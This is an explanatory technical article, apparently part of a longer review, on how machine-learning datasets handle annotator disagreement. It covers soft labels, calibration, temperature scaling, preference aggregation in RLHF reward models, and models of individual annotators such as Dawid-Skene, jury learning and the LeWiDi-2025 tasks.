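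The majority label can also depend on who the annotators are. In EPIC, a dataset of texts that annotators marked as ironic or not, men and women chose "ironic" about equally often (32% and 30% of the time). But Bisharat and colleagues found that the men's majority label differed from the women's on 26% of the items. Some of that difference may be chance, since two random halves of the annotators would also have different majority labels on some items.

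*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the boundary between hate speech and offensive speech in the HateXplain dataset. Its results suggest that majority labels make networks overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. It also acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from one annotator misreading the post, in which case the majority vote corrects an error.

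### One prediction for torn groups and divided ones

Soft labels keep the minority's share, but they don't separate doubt from disagreement. Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy. If a share p̄ of the population would call the photographed garment "blue" and the network gives "blue" a probability of q, its expected loss in bits is

L(q) = −p̄ log₂ q − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − q)

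The slope of this curve is zero only at q = p̄, so the best prediction is the population average. We can also write the loss as

L(q) = entropy of the average + divergence of q from the average

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0 when the prediction equals the average and positive otherwise. In group A, where everyone is torn, and in group B, where half are certain of "blue" and half of "white", p̄ is 0.5. The network therefore learns to answer 50/50 for both, at a cost of 1 bit per reply. If it answered 90/10 instead, it would pay 1.74 bits on average.

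A predictor that also took each respondent's identity as input could do better in group B. It would give "blue" a probability of 1 for people who see blue and 0 for people who see white, so it would never be wrong. In general, its lowest possible loss is the mean individual entropy.

| Group | Lowest loss without knowing the person | Lowest loss knowing the person | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
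| B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| C | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

This reduction in loss is the mutual information between label and annotator. A bigger network or dataset can't achieve it, because the photograph contains no information about who will look at it. A developer who sees the loss level off at 1 bit might conclude that replies to this photograph are unpredictable, which would be right for group A but completely wrong for group B.

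Bisharat and colleagues used the EPIC data to compare networks' predictions with men's and women's labels separately. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probability of each label and the share of people who chose it, so lower is better.

| Network | Score against men's labels | Score against women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
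| The same, with its probabilities adjusted afterwards | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on the shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Training on the shares helped both groups slightly, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.04. The network gives one prediction per text, which can't match both groups when they disagree about that text. The researchers point out that a group with fewer or more scattered labels is also harder to match, which may explain some of the gap.

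### Why a perfect predictor can look badly calibrated

Accuracy against majority labels is a poor measure of how well a network predicts people's answers. Bisharat and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their labels. One was trained on majority labels and the other on the share of annotators who chose each severity level. On a measure of accuracy that gives each level equal weight, the first scored 0.685 and the second 0.696. Their Brier scores against the shares, where lower is better, were 0.294 and 0.155.

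Calibration checks are a natural remedy to try because they test whether a network's stated probabilities are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Accuracy here normally means agreement with the majority label.

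Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority label penalizes a classifier that perfectly predicts how people divide. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on each of 100 items, and a classifier correctly gives the more popular label a probability of 75% every time. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% while its confidence is 75%, which gives a calibration error of 25 percentage points. A classifier that gave the more popular label a probability of 100% on every item would have an error of zero.

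They confirmed the problem on part of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 labels per sentence pair, using a language model called RoBERTa.

| Predictor | Calibration error against majority labels | Average distance from the human shares |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after adjustment | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| The human shares themselves | 0.25 | 0 |

The adjustment nearly eliminated the calibration error but brought the predictions only a little closer to what people answered. It led to fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. The problem is unusually large here because ChaosNLI consists of items that earlier annotators disagreed on. When everyone agrees on an item, the majority label and the shares of answers are the same, so the usual measure works.

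Baan and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions directly with the share of annotators who chose each label, one item at a time. To find out how close a predictor could realistically get, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the shares in that sample as predictions. RoBERTa's errors reached much larger values than the errors of these 20-vote samples.

They describe their standard as calibration to "human uncertainty", and they assume that all annotators draw their labels from one distribution. The measure requires only the weaker assumption that annotators are a random sample of people, but the name is accurate only under the stronger one. A network that answered 50/50 for group B would meet the standard perfectly, even though nobody in the group is uncertain.

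### Correcting confidence with the wrong labels

The adjustment in that experiment was temperature scaling, a common way to correct an overconfident network after training. A network produces a raw score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The ranking of the categories doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled items, usually with majority labels.

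When people split 70 to 30 on an item, scoring against the majority label rewards overconfidence. If q is the probability a model gives the more popular category, the loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. Scoring against the 70/30 split instead gives a loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove under simplifying assumptions that majority labels therefore lead to a temperature T that is too low.

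In an artificial example with three clusters of points, annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against a randomly chosen annotator's label from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have thought the network had improved.

The results on real data are less alarming. The table gives calibration errors against a randomly chosen annotator's label.

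| Network and dataset | No scaling | T fitted to majority labels | T fitted to human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% |

In all four cases, scaling with majority labels was better than no scaling, though it left much more error than scaling with the shares. These networks began so overconfident that even scaling with majority labels gave a T well above 1, whereas the network in the artificial example ended up with a T of 0.62.

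In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), choosing T with the shares also gave a better Brier score than choosing it with majority labels in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The average difference was 0.079 for language and only 0.003 for CIFAR-10H, where people mostly agree. Bisharat and colleagues are more positive about majority labels. On the cyberbullying comments, scaling with majority labels improved the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.182. This simple step closed about half the gap to the best achievable score, which was about 0.069 rather than zero because five votes are only a sample of opinion. Retraining on the shares and then adjusting the probabilities brought the score to 0.137.

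T is one number for the whole dataset, so a better T doesn't mean that a network has learned which items divide people. Tao and colleagues also tried a version that used no information about disagreement. They moved the same amount of probability from the majority label to the other categories on every item, then fitted T. This reduced the error to 1.57% for ResNet-50 and 4.16% for RoBERTa-Large, which is most of the improvement they got with real shares, so much of the benefit comes from making the network less confident about everything.

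They also found that one randomly chosen annotator's label per item was enough to fit T, because a dataset contains thousands of such draws from the population average. For the same reason, a well-chosen T doesn't show whether each person was torn or people disagreed with one another. Tao and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement as irreducible uncertainty inherent in the task, but in group B, knowing who was answering would eliminate it.

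### Where networks hesitate and where people disagree

Developers sometimes use a model's uncertainty to predict which items people will disagree on. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, tested this approach with 29 language models, 24 of them small and five with about a billion parameters. They calculated 11 measures of how difficult each ChaosNLI item was for the models. Some measures used only the models' predictions, such as the entropy of their probabilities or how often their predictions differed. Others also used the majority label, such as how early in training a model began to predict that label.

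The measures were only loosely related to human disagreement. The highest rank correlation with the entropy of people's votes was 0.44 on items from SNLI, a collection based on photo captions, and about 0.20 on items from MNLI, which draws on more varied texts. When disagreement was measured as the share of people outside the majority, the MNLI figure rose to 0.25. On MNLI, the average entropy of the small models' predictions had practically no correlation with human disagreement (−0.01).

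Measures that used the majority label generally did better. One reason is that a model can be uncertain about an easy item it has learned badly as well as about a hard one, and it can also be confident in a wrong answer. Models did make more mistakes on items that people disagreed on, so disagreement and difficulty are related.

Training on soft labels helped somewhat on DynaSent, a dataset of sentences that five people each labelled by sentiment. It raised the correlation between average model entropy and human entropy from 0.12 to 0.20 for the larger models, and from 0.13 to 0.14 for the small ones. Bisharat and colleagues found no such gain on the cyberbullying comments, where the correlation was about 0.12 with either kind of label. In their tests, a network's entropy was barely better than chance at picking out comments that annotators disagreed on.

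Five votes give only a rough measure of how divided a population is, which lowers all these correlations. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so its weak correlations are harder to attribute to a small number of votes. Mickus and colleagues did not tune their models individually, and they expect that more accurate models would match people somewhat better.

The human side of the comparison is also an average. When a network easily labels an item that people split over, it may have failed to capture their doubts, or it may have learned one of two readings that each seem obvious to the people who hold them. Mickus and colleagues say it would be useful to add annotators' own reports of uncertainty, and those reports could distinguish the two cases.

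### The case for predicting the average

The population average is still a reasonable target for a company that only wants to predict how the next customer will take a message.

Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels "is the ground truth". They trained networks on soft labels and on majority labels from the CIFAR-10H images, ChaosNLI and the POPQUORN politeness ratings.

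| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (selected images) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Accuracy improved significantly only on ChaosNLI, but the predictions came closer to the human shares on all three datasets. Divergence fell by 32% on CIFAR-10H and by 13% and 16% on the other two, an average of about 20%. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, which is the figure for CIFAR-10H alone.

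The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the human labels also rose, by 61% on average. The largest relative improvement was on ChaosNLI, from 0.13 to 0.28. That is still weak, and hardly supports the claim that the networks are uncertain where people are.

Apart from sampling error, the share of annotators who give each answer accurately measures how a population answers, but not what colour a garment is or how sure anyone feels.

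Pavlovic and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on the benefits, because they separated the effect of using soft labels from that of correcting wrong ones. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and computer-generated digits designed to be ambiguous. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained a network called LeNet on the original labels, a majority vote over the new answers, or soft labels based on the new answers. The table covers only images on which people's answers differed.

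| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST divergence | Generated digits, accuracy | Generated digits, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.214 | 56.3% | 1.612 |
| New majority vote | 73.7% | 1.661 | 60.7% | 0.905 |
| New soft labels | 76.6% | 0.669 | 65.1% | 0.479 |

On the generated digits, correcting the labels and softening them each raised accuracy by about 4 points. On MNIST, correcting the training labels did not raise accuracy, but scoring the networks against corrected test labels raised it by about 3 points on these images. Soft labels brought the predictions much closer to people's answers on both sets. Soft labels made almost no difference on MNIST images that everyone labelled the same way.

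This study is unusual in recording each annotator's own doubt. LeNet's confidence tended to be lower on MNIST images that a larger share of annotators had marked "unsure" at least once. The rank correlation was −0.70 after training on soft labels and −0.47 after training on majority votes. However, these images came from the training set, and the soft labels already included the "unsure" answers. The result shows that a network's confidence can reflect people's doubts when its training labels record them, but labels based on one click per person may not record them.

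Developers can also train a model to learn the average by drawing one hard label per item, with each label's probability equal to its share of the annotators' choices. This has the same expected objective as soft-label training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the two methods on CIFAR-10H, drawing new labels before each pass through the data. With all the clicks available, the loss against the human shares was 0.505 for drawn labels and 0.510 for soft labels, an insignificant difference. With only five clicks per image, drawn labels did slightly better (0.560 against 0.586). They did better in all 12 comparisons with few or moderate numbers of clicks, but five training runs per comparison were too few to establish the advantage firmly.

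When the researchers kept each drawn label for 50 passes instead of redrawing it more often, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669, because the network had time to learn accidental labels as if they were correct.

They also tested label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority label on every image and spreads it over the other categories. This reduced the loss from 0.728 to 0.626, nearly half of the improvement that the real shares achieved. The rest came from information about how people disagreed on particular images.

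### When the labels are preferences

Developers of language models average people's judgements too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to score responses from these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that response a beats response b with probability

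P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where u is the score. Each response has one score, as though a single person with some random inconsistency had made all the choices.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied choices made by people who want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as annotators' identities. They prove that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. In their version, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses, counting a comparison with itself as one half.

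The proof sets the slope of the loss to zero. If every pair is equally likely to come up and there is plenty of data, then for each response a the scores satisfy

Σ P(a beats b according to the scores) = Σ (share of people who chose a over b)

with both sums running over all responses b. The left side rises with u(a), so a response with a higher total on the right must have a higher score. The total on the right is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses.

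Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt, hedged or rambling answer. Sixty per cent of annotators rank the blunt answer first, the hedged one second and the rambling one last. The other 40% rank the hedged answer first, the rambling one second and the blunt one last.

| Answer | Against blunt | Against hedged | Against rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Hedged | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
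| Rambling | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The hedged answer gets the highest score, although 60% of people like the blunt one best. If the developers left out the rambling answer, which nobody puts first, the blunt answer would win by 0.55 to 0.45. The data would be identical if every annotator had the first set of preferences 60% of the time and the second set 40% of the time.

A compromise may be reasonable here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counts favour consensus candidates and suggests this is one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

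The results are worse when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users have high incomes and value an answer at 10 without the grant information and 9 with it. The other 20% have low incomes and value the answer at 10 without the information and 30 with it. Including the information raises the average value from 10 to 13.2, but 80% of choices favor the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

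More comparisons wouldn't help. If low-income users valued the fuller answer at 12 instead of 30, everyone would still make the same choices, but its average would be 9.6 and leaving the information out would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone. They also show that the reward model does rank responses correctly if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every response.

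Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response instead of one. On a dataset that mixed choices based on helpfulness with choices based on harmlessness, the response itself explained 53% of the variation in scores. On the separate halves it explained 89% and 77%, so the method did detect hidden context in the mixed data. But it can't identify what that context was. The researchers also count one person's inconsistent choices as hidden context, so a wide range could come from annotators who are torn or from annotators who disagree with each other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that comparisons alone don't determine both the average score and its spread, so it also uses rough ratings such as "good", "normal" and "bad".

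Later work has mostly strengthened the negative result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that even with only two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the damage as "distortion", the best achievable average value divided by the trained model's average value. In the grant example, distortion is 13.2/10, or 1.32. The paper assumes that people choose with some randomness, which makes its guarantees less pessimistic than if people always picked their favourite. Not everyone thinks the damage is severe. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Kazusato Oko and others whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

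Training on averaged scores can magnify the errors that averaging introduced. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), biases in preference data may grow when developers optimise a language model against the reward. If a hedged answer narrowly outscores the alternative, 0.63 to 0.57, the trained model can end up hedging nearly every time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one chosen target.

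Some disagreement in preference data may not reflect opposing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' choices range from signs of a stable preference to answers from people who had no preference until asked. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a divided comparison reflects lasting differences between people, answers hidden by a forced choice, or both. If 100 people split evenly between two responses, they might be two camps of 50, or they might all think the responses are equally good and have had no way to record it.

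## Which models keep track of who gave each label?

If a dataset stores an annotator ID with each label, a model can compare one person's answers across many items. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic way of doing this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate the error rate of each person who compiles a patient's medical record, even though often nobody can check the true answer.

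Their model assumes that every item has one true category, which nobody sees. The share of items that truly belong to category c is π(c). Each annotator w has an error table, in which e_w(k, c) is the probability that w answers k when the true category is c. Once the truth is fixed, annotators answer independently, so the probability of all the labels on one item is

Σ π(c) × Π e_w(k_w, c)

The sum runs over the categories, the product runs over the annotators who labelled the item, and k_w is the label that w gave. Fitting the model means finding the shares and error tables that make the whole dataset as probable as possible. This looks circular, because we need the true categories to work out the error tables and the error tables to work out the true categories. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

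1. Take the share of annotators who chose each category as a first guess at the probability that it is the true one.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts, and work out each annotator's error table and the share of items in each category.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities for each item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

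Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal label four pictures.

| Picture | Ann | Bob | Cal | First guess at "cat" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | Cat | Cat | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | Cat | Cat | Dog | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | Dog | Dog | Cat | 33% | 7% |
| 4 | Dog | Dog | Dog | 0% | 2% |

The first guesses add up to two cats among the four pictures, so π(cat) is 0.5. Ann said "cat" for pictures 1 and 2, which account for 1.67 of the two expected cats. Her estimated chance of recognising a cat is 1.67/2, or 0.83, and Bob's is the same. Cal said "cat" for pictures 1 and 3, so his is 1.33/2, or 0.67. Each annotator's estimated chance of recognising a dog is the same as for a cat.

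The model now compares two explanations for the labels on picture 2. The probability that it shows a cat, and that Ann and Bob were right and Cal was wrong, is 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or 0.116. The probability that it shows a dog, and that only Cal was right, is 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or 0.009. The chance of a cat is therefore 0.116/(0.116 + 0.009), or 93%. After a second round, it is above 99%. Cal's estimated accuracy keeps falling towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

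### When the minority isn't mistaken

The algorithm is useful for finding careless annotators without an answer key. It can also use labels from someone who consistently swaps two labels, because it learns to reverse their answers. If "cat" were "blue", "dog" were "white", and picture 2 were The Dress, the arithmetic would be the same. The model would give blue a probability close to 1 and count Cal's "white" as an error. That is correct if the question is about the garment in the shop, but Cal made no mistake if the question is what each viewer sees. If Ann and Bob had both seen white, the model would have given white the same high probability.

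The error tables record differences between people only as differences in reliability. Cal's table would look the same whether Cal guessed every time or was always sure of a different reading.

Many later models keep the idea of a single true answer and build on it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement, describes versions that also estimate how difficult each item is. One recent model, NUTMEG, allows a different answer for each demographic group, but it can still treat someone who disagrees with their group as mistaken.

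### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, dropped the true category and trained a network to predict each annotator's own labels. It needs only the texts, the labels and an anonymous code for each annotator. A language model called BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and each annotator has a small output layer that turns those numbers into a prediction. The training loss is

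Σ −log p_j(y_ij | x_i)

where y_ij is the label that annotator j gave to text x_i, and the sum covers only labels that exist. Each label therefore adjusts the output layer of the person who gave it, along with the shared part of the network. The trained network predicts how every annotator would label a new text, and a developer who needs one answer can take a majority vote over the predictions.

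The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had each marked some of the posts as hate speech or not, giving about three labels per post. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

| Network | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
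|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | Not tested | 20.5 |
| A whole network for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, one layer with a value per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared network, separate output layers | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Separate output layers did best on both measures and took hardly any extra time. But the researchers didn't score the majority-trained network against individual labels, so we can't tell from the 63.2 how much it helped to know who gave each label.

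They also used the variance among the predicted labels to estimate how much annotators would disagree about a post. This worked better than the usual ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. However, another network they trained to predict disagreement directly, without annotators' identities, did about as well. Developers who only want to flag divisive posts may not need to know who gave which label, but they do need that information to predict who will be on which side.

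With only one label per person, we can't tell whether the annotators of a single item were each unsure or were confident but disagreed. These networks therefore learn about individuals by assuming that a person treats similar items alike. If the network's output for Ann gives "hateful" a probability of 50%, she may be unsure about posts of that kind, or she may always flag some of them and never flag others, for a reason the network hasn't learned.

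### When each person has labelled little

Separate outputs work poorly for annotators who gave few labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and her co-authors also tested them on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled for emotions such as fear and joy. Of its 82 annotators, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and six of those had fewer than 100. Some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their outputs had no examples of it to learn from. Separate outputs scored higher than the majority-trained network on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate outputs scored higher on four, though the ranges of scores mostly overlapped.

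Statisticians deal with sparse data like this by using random effects. Suppose people rate how toxic comments are, and write person j's score for comment i as

score_ij = m_i + u_j + ε_ij

Here m_i is the average score that the population would give the comment, u_j is how far person j usually departs from that average, and ε_ij is whatever is left. The model assumes that the values of u_j follow a bell curve around zero with variance τ², and that ε_ij has variance σ². Fitting it means choosing the averages and variances that make the observed scores most probable, allowing for every possible value of u_j. If we know the averages and variances, the best estimate of u_j from n scores is

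u_j ≈ nτ² / (nτ² + σ²) × (person j's mean departure from the averages)

The fraction pulls estimates for people with few labels towards the population average. With invented values of 0.25 for τ² and 1 for σ², someone whose scores average one point above the population's gets an estimated difference of 0.2 points after one score, 0.5 after four and 0.9 after 36. For a new annotator, the model predicts a range of possible habits. The same method works for categories if it is applied to the log-odds of each answer.

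Chew and colleagues estimated a spread of this kind among the VariErr annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in log-odds. If a typical annotator departs from the consensus on 20% of items, someone one standard deviation above average would do so on about 25%.

Xu and Jurgens call this borrowing between people "partial pooling" and report that the most successful models in their survey use some form of it. But u_j is a single number, so it mainly measures strictness. Two people who are equally strict, one about insults to religion and the other about swearing, would get the same u_j. The leftover ε_ij also mixes a person's passing doubts with their settled view of that comment.

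### Learning a profile for each annotator

A longer list of numbers can describe more than strictness. In *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the network learns such a list, called an embedding, for each annotator. It adds the embedding to its representation of the text, with a weight that depends on both the person and the text. Training maximises

Σ log P(y | x, a)

over all the labels, where y is the label that annotator a gave to text x. The network then predicts a named annotator's label for a new text.

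The researchers also tried a second embedding, which averages learned embeddings of the labels the person gave to other texts. The table shows BERT's accuracy on individual labels with the first embedding. The last two columns come from a separate test on people not included in training.

| Dataset | Labels per annotator | Text only | With annotator | New people, text only | New people, with annotator |
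|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |
| GoEmotions | 2,361 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 1,059 annotators, 133 each | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 24 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| MultiDomain Agreement (hate speech) | 60 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |

Giving the network each annotator's identity helped a great deal with sentiment but hardly at all with hate speech in MultiDomain Agreement. It didn't help with new annotators on any of the five datasets, since the network had learned nothing about them.

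The second embedding alone raised accuracy on sentiment to 62.9%. It averages a person's labels without regard to the texts, so it records only how often the person used each label. The gain on sentiment may therefore come more from learning how people use a five-point scale than from learning what they think of particular subjects.

Anonymous codes don't fully protect annotators' privacy, because patterns of answers can evidently carry some information about who people are. When Deng and colleagues sorted the second kind of embedding for the sentiment dataset into five clusters, the most common demographic features differed from cluster to cluster, although the method had used no demographic data. Asking annotators directly for their age, race or politics adds to the risk, and Xu and Jurgens also warn that such records can misrepresent people's identities.

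### Choosing whose judgements count

Someone has to decide how to combine a model's predictions of individual labels. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the person who runs the classifier does this by picking a jury. A moderator might ask for 12 jurors, half of them women and a third of them Black, to judge whether a comment is toxic.

The model learns from 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Most people rated only 20 comments. It predicts each rating from the comment, the annotator's identifying code and characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The design comes from recommender systems, which predict how much a viewer will like a film by comparing viewers. Training minimises the squared difference between each person's rating and the model's prediction.

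To judge a new comment, the system draws many juries that fit the moderator's description, predicts each juror's rating and calculates each jury's mean. The verdict is the median of those means. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the predicted rating is 0.4 for members of one group and 1.5 for members of another, and a mean above 1 counts as toxic. A jury with seven members of the first group and five of the second has a mean of 0.86. Replacing one member of the first group with a member of the second raises the mean to 0.95, and replacing two raises it to 1.04, which reverses the verdict.

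On comments not used in training, the model's predictions of a single person's rating were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier trained on aggregated ratings. A version given people's groups but not their individual codes was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. For the mean rating of ten people, the model was off by 0.27 and the ordinary classifier by 0.41.

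Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members in the original pool of annotators, which was 74% White. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the ordinary classifier's. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments where the decisions differed, compared with 37% on the rest.

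Filling jury seats by race or gender invites stereotyping. The system reduces this risk by choosing individual annotators from the group and predicting each one's label separately, so two Black women on a jury can vote differently. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65, which suggests that the model learned something real about them. But it has to rely more on group membership when it has few labels from a person. Xu and Jurgens warn that a pattern across a group may not hold for any given member, and that this reliance can make predictions for small groups reflect stereotypes. Only 54 annotators in the test, for example, were conservative Hispanic men.

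Jury learning also loses information about how uncertain each juror is. The mean minimizes squared error, so a juror who is equally likely to rate a comment 0 or 4 gets a prediction of 2, the same as a juror who would always rate it 2.

### Grouping people who answer alike

Another way to cope with few labels per person is to group annotators who tend to agree and treat each group as one annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) does this without demographic information. It measures how much each pair of annotators agrees beyond chance on the items both labelled, and subtracts that from 1 to get a distance. A standard clustering method then uses these distances to form the groups. A network is trained with one output per group, using the group's majority label as the target.

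The researchers used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. In 25 of them, the method treated each annotator as a separate group, so only the other 15 allow a comparison between models trained on groups and models trained on individuals. When the researchers trained a separate model on each group's or each person's labels and combined the predictions by vote, groups scored higher on 11 of those 15. On tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, where one of the 11 annotators had given 7,982 labels and another only 676, F1 rose from 24.0 with individual models to 51.4 with three groups, and reached 71.8 with a shared network.

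These scores measure how well the models predict the majority label, so they don't show that the groups preserved minority views. The comparison with ordinary training is also less impressive than it looks, because the network trained on majority labels probably failed to learn the task at all on two sets of tweets. It scored 23.5 on the Pidgin tweets, about what it would get by calling every tweet negative, and 26.5 on Portuguese tweets from Mozambique, which is what it would get by calling every tweet neutral.

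Belay and colleagues set the number of groups to the smallest number of labels on any item, usually three. That number depends on the project's budget, not on how many viewpoints exist. The clustering method must also assign every annotator to a group, so it groups careless annotators with consistent ones.

In *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021) cluster items as well as annotators. Each combination of an item cluster and an annotator cluster has its own distribution of labels, so the model can represent two groups of annotators who agree about clear photographs and disagree about ambiguous ones, without treating either group as wrong. To train a classifier, though, Weerasoriya and colleagues average over the annotator clusters, weighting each by its size, so the training labels don't distinguish the groups.

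Any such grouping works only if a person's answer to one item helps predict their answer to another. Groups would have helped predict how people saw Wallisch and Karlovich's pictures of crocs, but they would have been almost useless for predicting how the same people saw The Dress.

### How well can models predict individuals?

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition tested this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks, which were to predict the share of annotators who gave each label and to predict each annotator's answer. The table covers the second task. For irony and VariErr, the error is the share of wrong answers, and for the other two datasets it is the average distance from the person's rating as a fraction of the scale. The baseline always gives the most frequent label.

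| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| VariErr | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The baseline ignores both the text and the person, so these gaps don't show how much it helps to know who gave each label. The winning team tested this directly. Its system, Opt-ICL, gives a large language model examples of how a person labelled other items and asks it to label a new one the same way. These examples greatly improved predictions across the datasets, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful with a smaller model, and Xu and Jurgens call the evidence on demographic information mixed.

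The very low errors on paraphrases and VariErr call for some caution because the best systems there also used annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label.

The irony dataset was the hardest, and only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline on it. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that its large number of annotators could be the reason, but the sarcasm dataset has more annotators and far fewer labels from each, and its error fell by about a third. Sarcasm was rated on a six-point scale, which may leave more room for habits that a model can learn than the yes-or-no question used for irony. The irony dataset also covers nine languages, which may add to the difficulty.

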